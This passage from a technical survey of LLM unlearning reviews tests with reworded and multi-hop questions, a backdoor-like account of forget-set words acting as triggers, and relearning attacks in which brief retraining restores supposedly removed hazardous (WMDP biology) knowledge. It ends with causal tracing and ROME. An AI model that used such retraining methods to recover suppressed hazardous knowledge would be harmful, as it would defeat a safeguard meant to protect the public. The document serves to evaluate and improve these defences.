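For the historical events, Singh and colleagues included five rewordings of each question in the training data, different from those in the test, which may be why several methods did so well. The comparison with RWKU can't confirm this, because the models and the type of training text also differed. Some of the methods with low scores also damaged the model. After gradient ascent with a retain loss was used to unlearn the historical events, a judge usually preferred the original model's answers to general requests, but it rated JensUn's answers about equal to the original's.

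JensUn treats every token alike and trains the model to answer "No idea". Its advantage comes from its loss, which has a small gradient at the start of training. If q is the probability of the next token of "No idea", the absolute gradients on the model's logits sum to q(1 − q) × ln((1 + q)/q), compared with 2(1 − q) for the usual loss. At the start q might be 0.001, which gives about 0.007 instead of about 2. The retain loss has no gradient at that point because the model has not yet changed, so a strong forget loss would do damage before the retain loss could counteract it.

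Worst-case scoring suits hazardous knowledge because an attacker can also ask again, but it makes small remnants of knowledge look large. A model with an independent 5% chance of answering each of 15 rewordings correctly has a 54% chance of doing so at least once. Answers to rewordings are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice. Yes-or-no questions are a worse problem because a model that guesses will almost always be right at least once. TOFU has many such questions, and Singh and colleagues wrote questions about specific names, dates and places partly to avoid them.

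Yüce and colleagues' worst-case scores on TOFU may therefore understate forgetting, but they still show a large difference that did not appear in a test of exact wording. In their comparison of token-targeted methods, the small model had to forget 20 authors. The noun rule FUNDIAL reduced extraction strength, which measures how readily a model completes the exact answer, from 0.706 to 0.047, and ATWU reduced it to 0.035. On reworded questions, FUNDIAL reduced the judge's worst-case score by only 41%, compared with 84% for ATWU. Yüce and colleagues explain that extraction strength is zero even if the model gets every token right except the last. Lowering the probability of a few nouns can therefore spoil an exact match while leaving the knowledge in the model.

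ATWU is weaker with small forget sets here too. The worst-case score fell from 93.1 to about 15 with 20 authors, from 90.5 to 37.5 with 10, and from 90.0 to 52.5 with 2.

The variant of SHRED that also suppresses likely alternatives is a more direct remedy for synonyms. However, Hu and colleagues suppress the most likely tokens only until their combined probability reaches 90%, so if "Bergen" alone has 0.95, the variant removes no other token. It makes a difference only where the model is less certain. If "Bergen" has 0.5, "Norway" 0.3 and "a" 0.15, it removes all three, including the harmless article. It also leaves the wording of the questions unchanged.

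### Harmless questions that contain a forgotten word

Unlearning can also affect unrelated questions. Consider the question "Ilse Varnholt has twelve apples and gives away five. How many are left?" The answer doesn't depend on her biography, but a model that has learned to fail when her name appears may get it wrong. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that a single word from the forget set can make an unlearned model misbehave on an otherwise ordinary question, even when the user means no harm.

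They compare this to a backdoor, in which an attacker uses training data to make a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. In unlearning, the forget set corresponds to the attacker's data. Because RMU pushes every forget-set token towards the same activations, each of these tokens can become a trigger. On this account, unlearning hides the knowledge and also makes the model less reliable.

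Dang and colleagues argue that NPO and similar methods have much the same effect. If one adds small random noise with variance μ to the activations on a forget text, the expected loss rises by about

(μ/2) × the trace of H

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activations. They assume that the loss curves upwards, which makes the trace positive. Adding noise, as RMU in effect does, therefore raises the loss on the forget text, and raising that loss is what NPO aims at directly. The approximation holds only for small noise, and RMU can move activations a long way, so the argument makes the similarity plausible without proving it.

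For harmless questions, they model a forgotten word as noise with variance η in the activations of the unlearned model. The change in the output then follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

η JᵀJ

where J measures how strongly the output depends on the activations. A developer can reduce the harm by making J smaller. Their remedy, random noise augmentation, adds a little independent noise to the activations on retain-set text during unlearning, so that the model learns to answer normally despite the disturbance. They report that it made unlearned models significantly more robust to forgotten words while preserving both forgetting and performance on the retain set. It works with RMU and its variants as well as with NPO and other preference-based methods.

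The backdoor account would also explain why Pal and colleagues' unlearned models wrote nonsense about urinary infections. Selecting fewer tokens should create fewer triggers, but each could still disrupt answers to harmless questions, because a name or technical term rarely shows by itself whether a question is harmful.

### Questions that combine facts

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) provided the early evidence on multi-hop questions in *Breaking Chains*. They adapted MQuAKE, a collection of real-world facts and questions that link them, and made two models forget 5% of the individual facts. They then asked multi-hop questions that depended on a forgotten fact. Questions in the collection linked 2.3 facts on average, one of which was in the forget set. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model's top prediction was correct, before and after NPO with further training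 on the retain set.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Phi 3.5 Mini before | Phi 3.5 Mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, forgotten fact | 99.2 | 66.8 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| Multi-hop, including a forgotten fact | 98.1 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 88.5 |
| Multi-hop, retained facts only | 98.3 | 95.4 | 81.5 | 90.2 |

Llama still answered 90.0% of the multi-hop questions and two-thirds of the direct ones. If the forgetting had fully carried over to the multi-hop questions, that score would have fallen to about 66%. Instead it fell by 8 points, and 3 of those may reflect general damage, since the score on retained facts fell by that much. In Phi, direct recall fell by more than half while multi-hop accuracy rose. Choi and colleagues suspect that Phi had trained too little on this type of data and benefited from the extra training on the retain set. In both models, then, most of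 the forgetting was limited to the direct questions.

Guessing may explain part of this gap. The answer to a multi-hop question is often broader than the forgotten fact. For example, a model can guess a person's continent more easily than their home town. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that people may disagree about which multi-hop questions a model should stop answering, because nearly every fact connects to others.

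One remedy, MUNCH, splits a question into simpler ones, has the original model answer each, and measures how uncertain the unlearned model is about those answers. If it is too uncertain about any of them, the system refuses to reply. This could work for a company that runs the model on its own computers, but not for published weights, because the system needs the original model, which still has the knowledge.

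UGBench includes a similar test with questions that combine two facts. On an 8-billion-parameter model trained for step-by-step reasoning, gradient ascent with a retain loss left an average word overlap with the correct answer of 58% on direct questions, 60% on reworded ones and 75% on those that combined two facts. The other seven methods, including PERMU, showed the same pattern. The comparison doesn't include scores from before unlearning, so some of the difference may have existed beforehand.

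Answers to aliased and reversed questions were also hard to remove. After gradient ascent on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, word overlap was 92% when the question used another name for its subject, and 84% when it gave the answer and asked for the subject. A model trained without the forget set scored 50% on both.

### Deducing a removed fact from retained ones

A model can sometimes infer a missing fact from others that it was supposed to keep. Suppose the forget set contains the fact that Ilse Varnholt's father is Per, while the retain set contains the facts that her mother is Marta and that Marta's husband is Per. Even if unlearning removes the fact about her father, the model can probably still infer who he is. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove one of the facts about Marta as well. If the model could also infer the answer from facts about Ilse's brother, the developer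 would have to remove one of those too.

Ruihan Wu and colleagues call this stricter goal deep unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes their 2025 benchmark, Eval-DU, which has 700 facts about 100 invented people and 48 logical rules that connect the facts. Choosing better tokens within the forget text cannot solve the problem, because the supporting facts are in other texts. A retain loss makes deep unlearning harder because it trains the model to keep those supporting facts.

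FaithUn, another 2025 benchmark, tests for both too little and too much forgetting. It has 664 basic questions about 200 famous people and other well-known subjects, plus 1,992 rewordings and 1,714 multi-hop questions that the model should also fail. Another 4,671 questions have the same answer as a forgotten fact but concern something unrelated, and the model should still get these right. A model that has forgotten where Ilse Varnholt grew up should still name Bergen as the home of another writer. A method that makes "Bergen" unlikely everywhere would pass the direct test but fail this one. Qian and colleagues cite a case from the FaithUn paper in which an unlearned model may no longer state an actor's nationality but can still name the continent of his country.

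### Six forms of indirect question

Most multi-hop tests use one form of question, a chain in which each step's answer is the subject of the next step. An August 2026 benchmark by Qian and colleagues uses six forms taken from logic. The table illustrates them with invented facts.

| Form | What the question combines | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | Two linked facts | Ilse Varnholt's home town and the country it lies in |
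| Rule (modus ponens) | A general rule and a case it covers | Schools in Bergen teach sailing, and she went to one |
| Alias (Leibniz's law) | A fact and another name for its subject | Her home town, asked under her pen name |
| Shared property (conjunctive composition) | Two facts with something in common | The town that she and a certain painter both come from |
| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | A set of options and those that do not apply | The only town left on a list |
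| Backward (modus tollens) | A rule and a case that does not fit it | Someone who never learned to sail did not go to school in Bergen |

GPT-4o wrote the questions without naming the forgotten fact, and other models checked that each broke down into the intended steps and had a single answer. There are 500 questions of each form about general facts from MQuAKE, and a smaller set about the Harry Potter books. Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models. Their forget-quality score compares accuracy on the same questions before and after unlearning:

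forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after / accuracy before)

The score is the percentage by which accuracy falls after unlearning. It is 75 if accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, zero if accuracy stays the same, and −20 if accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. Accuracy can rise because an unlearning step raises the probability of any answer whose gradient points the opposite way from that of the forgotten one. Unlearning may also change how a model phrases or reasons through its answers. Yüce and colleagues use the same kind of ratio but count negative values as zero, which would hide increases in accuracy.

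The table gives forget quality for four of the methods on two of the models. Higher numbers mean more forgetting.

| Model and method | Direct | Chain | Rule | Alias | Shared | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
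| Llama 3.1 8B, PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, gradient ascent | 29.3 | 24.1 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 52.3 | 7.4 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, NPO | 28.4 | 25.3 | 27.5 | 24.1 | 33.2 | 4.7 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, RMU | 17.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 | 19.0 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, PALU | 80.4 | 67.4 | 62.9 | 82.3 | 85.7 | 79.8 | −0.9 |

Results vary most between question forms for PALU, which acts only on the first tokens of a sensitive passage. On Qwen3 14B, it cut accuracy on direct questions by about four-fifths but did not reduce accuracy on backward questions. On Llama, it had little effect on direct questions but a large effect on questions about aliases, shared properties and elimination. Scores on direct questions evidently do not reliably predict scores on the other forms, and can either overstate or understate the effect of unlearning.

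Results on the chain questions differed by type of method. Two of the six methods, PALU and attention shifting, target particular tokens. Attention shifting trains the model to pay less attention to important forget-set tokens. With both methods, all three models forgot less on chain questions than on direct ones. With the other four methods, this happened in only 4 of 12 cases. We would expect this pattern if acting on a few answer tokens leaves the fact's other connections in place. But the sample is small, and Qian and colleagues tuned each method separately for each model.

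The backward questions are harder to interpret. In one example from the Harry Potter set, the question states a rule about Dumbledore's students, mentions someone who does not fit it, and asks what follows. Someone who had never read the books could answer that. If many backward questions are like this, PALU's −0.9 shows that the model can still follow an argument, but it is weak evidence of whether the fact survived.

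A high score on an indirect form could likewise mean that the model has become worse at reasoning. PALU cut Llama's score on a separate reasoning test to 49.9% of its original value, which may explain some of PALU's success on elimination and shared properties. Weaker reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because RMU kept 99.2% of the original reasoning score and had nearly the same pattern.

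Some of the figures also seem inconsistent. Attention shifting scored −54.8 on rule questions with Llama, meaning accuracy rose by more than half. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the model must have answered at most 65% of these questions correctly before unlearning, yet Qian and colleagues describe all three models as scoring above 80%. They also report an overall forget quality of 93.0 for PALU on Llama with general facts. No average of the seven scores in the table could be that high, so the overall figure and the table probably come from different questions or runs.

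Qian and colleagues then tried three published recovery attacks on questions that the models could no longer answer after unlearning. The attacks succeeded more often on multi-hop questions than on direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons. A fact that the model no longer states may therefore still support its answers to related questions. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in the network's middle layers, where the correct answer often reappeared.

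### Tests on hazardous proxies

The reworded and multi-hop tests above all concern general facts, history, invented people or fiction. Qian and colleagues limit their conclusions to explicit facts and exclude harmful behaviour. In the nearest experiments on hazardous proxies, Wang and colleagues applied eight methods to 50 samples from WMDP's biology set, but asked about them only in the original wording. Word overlap with the correct answers was still 80% to 83% afterwards, so the methods had removed little that a reworded question could recover.

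*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) examines whether forgetting holds up over several turns of conversation, using WMDP's biology and computer security material as its forget set. The problem is related because a user can approach a fact in stages during a conversation.

Applying the six forms to WMDP would require more than rewording its multiple-choice questions, because the important knowledge is often a relation between steps. For example, patients are advised to take levothyroxine and calcium tablets four hours apart. A patient who takes levothyroxine at seven might ask for the earliest time to take calcium, and the answer is eleven. A method that suppressed "four" in the original sentence would have applied no loss to "eleven", and testing only the length of the gap would not show whether the model could still give the right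 time.

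## What brief retraining brings back

Rewording a question cannot show what an unlearned model's weights still contain, because the model may hold a fact and fail to state it under every prompt anyone tries. In a relearning attack, the attacker looks for such facts by training the model a little further and then asking again. The attacker must be able to train the model, either because its weights are public or because the company that runs it sells training as a service.

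### Training on some facts and testing others

Suppose a developer has removed the birth years of 100 invented people from a model. The simplest test would be to train the model on all 100 birth years again and then ask for them, but even a model that had truly forgotten them would relearn them, because the training text contains the answers. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method of that name, reports a test of this kind on the whole TOFU forget set. Both BLADE and a rival method, PDU, scored worse at forgetting after the retraining, but this doesn't show that the knowledge was still in the model. Measuring how fast the model relearns is not much better. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that there is no reliable baseline for how long a model without the knowledge should take.

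They solve this by splitting the removed facts at random, training on one part and testing on the other. In the example, the model would train on the birth years of 80 people and then answer questions about the remaining 20, including Ilse Varnholt. Other people's birth years contain no information about hers, so if the model now gives the right years for most of the 20, those years must still have been in its weights.

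Training on some facts can bring back others if a single change to the weights was suppressing all of them. Suppose the original model scores "1951" 6 points above any other year for Ilse Varnholt. Unlearning leaves that link in place but lowers the score of the stored year for everyone in the forget set, by 8 points in her case. The right year is now 2 points behind, so the model answers wrongly. Training on the other 80 people removes this suppression, and her 6-point lead returns. If unlearning had erased the lead itself, training on other people would not restore it.

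Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. Had Ilse Varnholt been born in 1952, the weights after unlearning should look the same, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, the requirement is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and I for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so accuracy on the held-out facts serves as an estimate.

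The estimate is more trustworthy when it is high than when it is low. Deeb and Roger concede that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case training on some facts might not bring back the rest. To test a difficult case, they trained only the first half of a model's layers on random birthdays until the model got 98% of them right. They then ran unlearning on only the second half, which left the knowledge in the first half intact. The retain set was other people's birthdays, which pushed unlearning to suppress particular people's dates instead of birthdays in general. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can therefore find knowledge hidden person by person, at least in this artificial case.

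### The need for a reference model

Few facts are as independent as random birthdays. In TOFU, for example, someone who knows an author's country and genre can make a fair guess at some of the other answers. Retraining also teaches a model the format of the test and the range of likely answers. The control is to give the same training to a retrained reference model, which never learned the forget set, and compare the gains:

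recovered knowledge ≈ gain of the unlearned model − gain of the reference model

For example, if retraining raises accuracy from 30% to 70% in the unlearned model and from 30% to 40% in the reference model, about 30 of the unlearned model's 40 points came from knowledge that was still in its weights. This estimate is approximate, especially if the two models start at different accuracies.

Deeb and Roger ran such a control for their random birthdays. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The margin of error was up to 5.5 points, so learning some of the birthdays helped the model very little with the others.

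Reference models also vary, because training a large network is never exactly repeatable. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured this variation by rebuilding its references. At the 90th percentile, results for individual facts shifted by 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In the least stable model family, the shift was 2.92 nats, a factor of about 19. A modest difference from the reference on one fact therefore means little, and a fair comparison has to average over many facts.

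When a model learned hazardous knowledge in pretraining, a reference model is usually too expensive to build. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that researchers should then use the strongest substitute available and state what it is. The early relearning studies on hazardous knowledge instead used training text that did not contain the answers.

### The studies of 2024

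Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, assumed an attacker who can train the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the complete forget set. In one test, they used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten TOFU authors. They then retrained it on forget-set text that never mentioned certain book titles, and asked for those titles. After light unlearning, the model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made recovery harder.

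Their test on WMDP used general background text, which they checked for direct answers to the test questions. They asked 70 questions without showing the answer options, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. The original model, Zephyr, scored 5.92.

| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 1.09 | 5.20 |
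| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

In each case, retraining restored about five-sixths of the lost score. Some of that gain may be recovered fluency, because the score measures how relevant a reply is to the question, and a model that has stopped writing gibberish will score higher even if its facts are wrong. There was no reference model to show how large this effect was. After retraining, a model unlearned with RMU could again choose the right option in a multiple-choice test, but Hu, Fu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences with the removed knowledge.

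Multiple-choice accuracy avoids the problem of fluency. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used it to compare unlearning with ordinary training to refuse. They assumed access to the weights and retrained each model on as few as ten texts from the retain set, which by definition does not contain the knowledge under test. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4.

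| Method | Before retraining | After retraining on ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 |
| Training to refuse | 27.9 | 57.0 |

After retraining on ten texts that leave the subject out, the RMU model regained 92% of its lost accuracy, the refusal-trained model 80% and the NPO model 66%, while accuracy on MMLU changed by less than 2 points. Ten such texts cannot teach a model the answers to 1,273 questions, so nearly all of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights. RMU was meant to back up refusal training, but it was a weaker safeguard against an attacker who can retrain the model.

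This result also supports the explanation that RMU makes a model break down on a topic's vocabulary. The retain set covers material such as general biology, which shares much of its vocabulary with the hazardous papers. A little training on ordinary biology text could therefore repair the breakdown without adding any hazardous facts.

Deeb and Roger's study, which appeared a month later, covered more kinds of knowledge. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of major events in the 20th century, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions from which they had removed overlapping items. They applied RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers, and limited the damage to retained knowledge to 5%. They then retrained each model on about 630 facts and tested it on 157 others. Their recovery rate is

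accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate, which is accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy, was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, but a model that only guessed would score 25%, a rate of 36%. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both the 70% and the 61.6% gives a rate of 81%, which is still most of the knowledge. Even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on the retained material dropped to 25%, retraining brought back most of the event years.

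In the MMLU test, retraining on some unlearned subjects also brought back knowledge of others. Deeb and Roger sorted the exam into ten broad categories with little information in common, unlearned five, retrained the model on four of those and tested it on the fifth. Knowledge of business, for example, returned after training on subjects such as chemistry. Chemistry questions do not teach business, so the training must have reversed something that unlearning had done to all five categories. It is less clear from this test whether retraining on a subject outside the forget set would have the same effect.

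### Facts from pretraining and from fine-tuning

On the random birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but this time the rates for gradient ascent with a retain loss and training on wrong answers stayed below 35%. If the original model knew almost all of the birthdays, a model that had never seen any would have had a rate of about 31%. These two methods therefore seem to have left little that retraining could recover.

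Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one set of facts taught this way. Their result agrees with other evidence that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove. A method can therefore pass a relearning test on TOFU's fictitious authors and fail the same test on hazardous knowledge.

Their design has since become a standard test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies it to the event years and to WMDP's biology and computer security questions, retraining on 80% of the forget set and testing on the other 20%. It averages neighbouring accuracy measurements taken during retraining and reports the highest average. The highest score suits a security test because an attacker can stop retraining at the best moment, and averaging makes that score less likely to be a lucky fluctuation.

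### Retraining after token-targeted unlearning

Deeb and Roger also tried a simple form of token-targeted unlearning. In a sentence about when the World Health Organization was founded, only the token or tokens for the year are informative, and they thought that applying the forget loss to the rest might confuse the model. They applied it only to the year, both for gradient ascent with a retain loss and for training on wrong answers. This made no significant difference compared with applying it to every token. They give no figures, but the test is useful because the facts came from pretraining and it was clear which tokens carried them, so poor token selection cannot explain the lack of improvement.

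An experiment by Hu, Fu and colleagues suggests why lowering the probability of the right tokens may not be enough. They trained a model to memorize long lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next, they retrained it on the same lists, cut off after "Anthony". This text did not contain "Mark", yet "Mark" became more likely again as "Anthony" did, because unlearning had made both names improbable without breaking the link between them. The pair returned more often when the original training had repeated it more. With seven copies in the original lists, the model eventually produced the pair in every test, compared with 23% of tests with three copies and none with one.

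The unlearning in this experiment acted on every token. A method that acts on fewer tokens could leave more links untouched. PALU, which acts only on the start of a sensitive passage, seems especially vulnerable to retraining, since restoring the start might also restore the rest.

Hu and colleagues, who developed SHRED, ran the main relearning test of a token-targeted method. They retrained several unlearned models and a reference model on 40 of the 400 question-answer pairs in a TOFU forget set. The table shows how much the average probability of the correct forget-set answers rose.

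| Model | Rise after retraining | Rise beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.05 | – |
| SHRED | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.62 |

If the average covers all 400 pairs, learning the 40 training pairs perfectly would add at most 0.1. The reference model's rise of 0.05 is therefore about what one would expect from the training pairs alone. SHRED's rise was three times as large, so some of the knowledge it was meant to remove was probably still there, but NPO and RMU regained much more.

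The size of SHRED's advantage is uncertain. Hu and colleagues write that NPO and RMU had brought the measure close to zero before retraining, but in their main results they report 0.294 for NPO and 0.823 for RMU. A probability of 0.823 cannot rise by 0.67, so the relearning test must have used a different version of the RMU model. We cannot tell whether the comparison was fair without knowing how much utility that version had lost.

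It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from selecting tokens, because SHRED's loss is very different from NPO's and RMU's. Running SHRED's loss on every token and then retraining would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of token selection. The result also comes from a single benchmark of invented facts.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also retrains on 40 of 400 TOFU pairs but expresses recovery on a scale that takes account of where each model started:

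recovery = (p − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

Here p is the current probability of the forget-set answers, p₀ is the probability just after unlearning, and p₁ is the original model's probability. A value of 0 means that nothing has come back, and 1 means that everything has. This scale makes it easier to compare methods that suppress the answers to different degrees. But it does not subtract what a model with no knowledge of the authors would learn from the 40 pairs, so even perfect unlearning would score above 0. Adding the paper's own training term to SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, lowered recovery in all three runs, by an average of 0.10.

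Wu and Zhou did not test whether TokenUnlearn withstands relearning, though they acknowledge that acting on a small share of tokens may leave traces that a relearning attack could exploit. Their lower WMDP scores therefore show that the model answers fewer questions correctly after unlearning, but not that this drop would survive retraining.

### Recovery from unrelated text

Retraining on unrelated text is a strong relearning test because the text cannot supply the missing facts, so any that return must still have been in the weights. The test also matters to developers who never expect an attack, since a customer might adapt a model to an ordinary task and bring back hazardous knowledge by accident.

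Pal and colleagues took Zephyr models that had undergone unlearning with NPO and fine-tuned them on up to 600 school mathematics problems or up to 600 news articles. Some of the removed knowledge came back. In some cases, including the biology models fine-tuned on mathematics, more of it came back, and faster, when the forget set had been small. Pal and colleagues suggest that the new training can override the unlearning when it uses more examples than the unlearning did.

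Unlearning with 30 articles scored as well as unlearning with 600 in tests immediately afterwards, so equal scores at that point don't rule out a difference in durability. It is unknown whether acting on fewer tokens also makes unlearning less durable. A method that selects a fifth of the tokens in every article still covers the whole range of articles, which a random 5% of the articles does not.

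Studies disagree about how much removed knowledge retraining on unrelated text can restore. In the experiment with first names, Hu, Fu and colleagues found that retraining on meaningless text raised the success rate only from 0% to 9%, and they concluded that related text matters. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, compared retraining texts at three levels of relevance to the removed topic and supports a similar conclusion.

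*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) disputes BLUR's conclusion that retraining on related text brings back more knowledge. BLUR's three collections of text differed in size, and recovery was measured after one pass through each, so models trained on a larger collection received more updates. With the same number of updates for every collection, and the best result taken from any point in training, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even Latin filler text brought back about as much as text about the characters.

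That result depends on how they measured recovery, which was by counting how many words a model's answers shared with the original model's answers. If unlearning has left a model writing gibberish, any training that gets it writing normal sentences again will raise this overlap, whether or not the model recovers the facts. Łucki and colleagues' multiple-choice scores are less open to this objection, although their retraining texts were closer in subject to the removed material.

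Part of the disagreement comes from the word "unrelated", which can mean text in the same field that lacks the answers, text on a different subject, or text with no meaning. The evidence that retraining brings back the knowledge is strong for text in the same field and weaker for meaningless text. Even so, a company that sells training as a service could not protect an unlearned model just by rejecting training data with hazardous content.

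### Resistance and collapse

A model that regains nothing after retraining may have lost the knowledge, but it may also never have forgotten it, or be too damaged to answer questions. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) distinguish the last two cases by looking at how unlearning changed the model internally.

For each parameter, they measure how strongly the loss on a set of texts responds to a small change in that parameter:

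Fᵢ = the average of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)² over the texts

They compute these values before and after unlearning for hazardous text, harmless text in the same field, and Wikipedia articles, and express the size of the change as a percentage of the original values. A large change on Wikipedia articles is a sign of general damage.

They then retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each unlearned with a different method, and measured how much accuracy on WMDP came back. The table gives the results for the three groups they found. In the table, DPO means preference training on the forget set.

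| Group | Methods | Change on hazardous text | Change on Wikipedia | Accuracy regained, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | Up to 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but still working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Broken | Gradient ascent with and without a retain loss, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

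Gradient ascent pushed accuracy on the hazardous questions down to chance by ruining the model, and a short round of retraining could not repair the damage. This is why it looks far more resistant than RMU if you read only the last column. The methods in the top row show no recovery because they had removed almost no hazardous knowledge.

RMU regained 27.4 points of accuracy, and Adaptive-RMU, a variant of it, regained 30.2. Ataee and Triantafillou report the losses from unlearning as percentages of the original accuracy, which can be converted to points. Gradient ascent cut accuracy by 55.1%, to about the chance level of 25%, so the original accuracy must have been about 56%. RMU therefore lost about 27 points (48.4%) and Adaptive-RMU about 30 (53.9%), so by this estimate both models regained everything they had lost.

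A small gain in the middle group does not necessarily mean resistance to relearning either. DPO had lowered accuracy by only about 5 points by the same estimate, so there was little to regain. A fair report of a relearning test should therefore include how much the model lost in unlearning and how well it performs in general, as well as how much it regained in retraining. By that standard, SHRED's small rise on TOFU is more encouraging than gradient ascent's on WMDP, because SHRED had made the forget-set answers improbable while the model's overall utility score held up.

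Ataee and Triantafillou also measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. After RMU, perplexity was about 10,000 times higher on hazardous text, about 100 times higher on harmless text in the same field, and unchanged on Wikipedia articles. An increase this large means that the model could hardly predict the text at all, which again fits a breakdown on the field's vocabulary. If the model had only lost some facts, just a few words per sentence would have become harder to predict.

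Across the 11 models, those that changed more on hazardous text tended to regain more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Much of this correlation probably comes from the three models that had barely changed and had nothing to regain, so it is little help in predicting which of the working models would best resist retraining.

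## Where the network stores facts and what unlearning changes there

Retraining can show that a fact was still in the weights, but not where it was or why the model had stopped stating it. To find out, researchers look inside the network, and they must distinguish a position in the text from a location in the network. In the sentence "Ilse Varnholt grew up in Bergen", the model expresses the fact when it predicts "Bergen", but it may have recalled the fact several tokens earlier, while processing "Varnholt". The weights used for that recall are the same at every position and also help recall facts about many other people.

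Token-targeted methods select positions in the text but don't control which weights change, because the gradient of the loss on a word such as "Bergen" reaches nearly every weight in the network.

### Tracing a fact through the network

Current language models are transformers, which process text as a grid. Each column of the grid is a token, each row is a layer, and each cell holds a list of activations. The activations h at position i after layer l are

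h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and m comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Each layer thus adds to a running total. The model predicts the next token from the top cell of the last column.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the cells on which a fact depends. The program runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle":

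1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the program saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the input representation of "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of which building the text is about.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but puts the saved activations back into one cell, and the later layers continue from there.

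The effect of that cell is

p("Seattle" with noise and one cell restored) − p("Seattle" with noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one cell in the corrupted run raised the probability to 0.4, the effect of that cell would be 0.399, and the cell would carry a good part of what the model needs. Researchers often restore five or ten adjacent layers together, so the method identifies a region rather than an exact layer.

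Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single cell at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. This effect came mainly from the MLPs, whose outputs at that token contributed up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The effect at the subject's name was a new finding, whereas they had expected strong effects in the top layers at the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

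They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add remembered properties to it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME. It treats one matrix of MLP weights, W, as a memory that returns a value v, the subject's properties, when it receives a key k, the subject's representation. ROME changes W so that

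W(new) × k = v(new)

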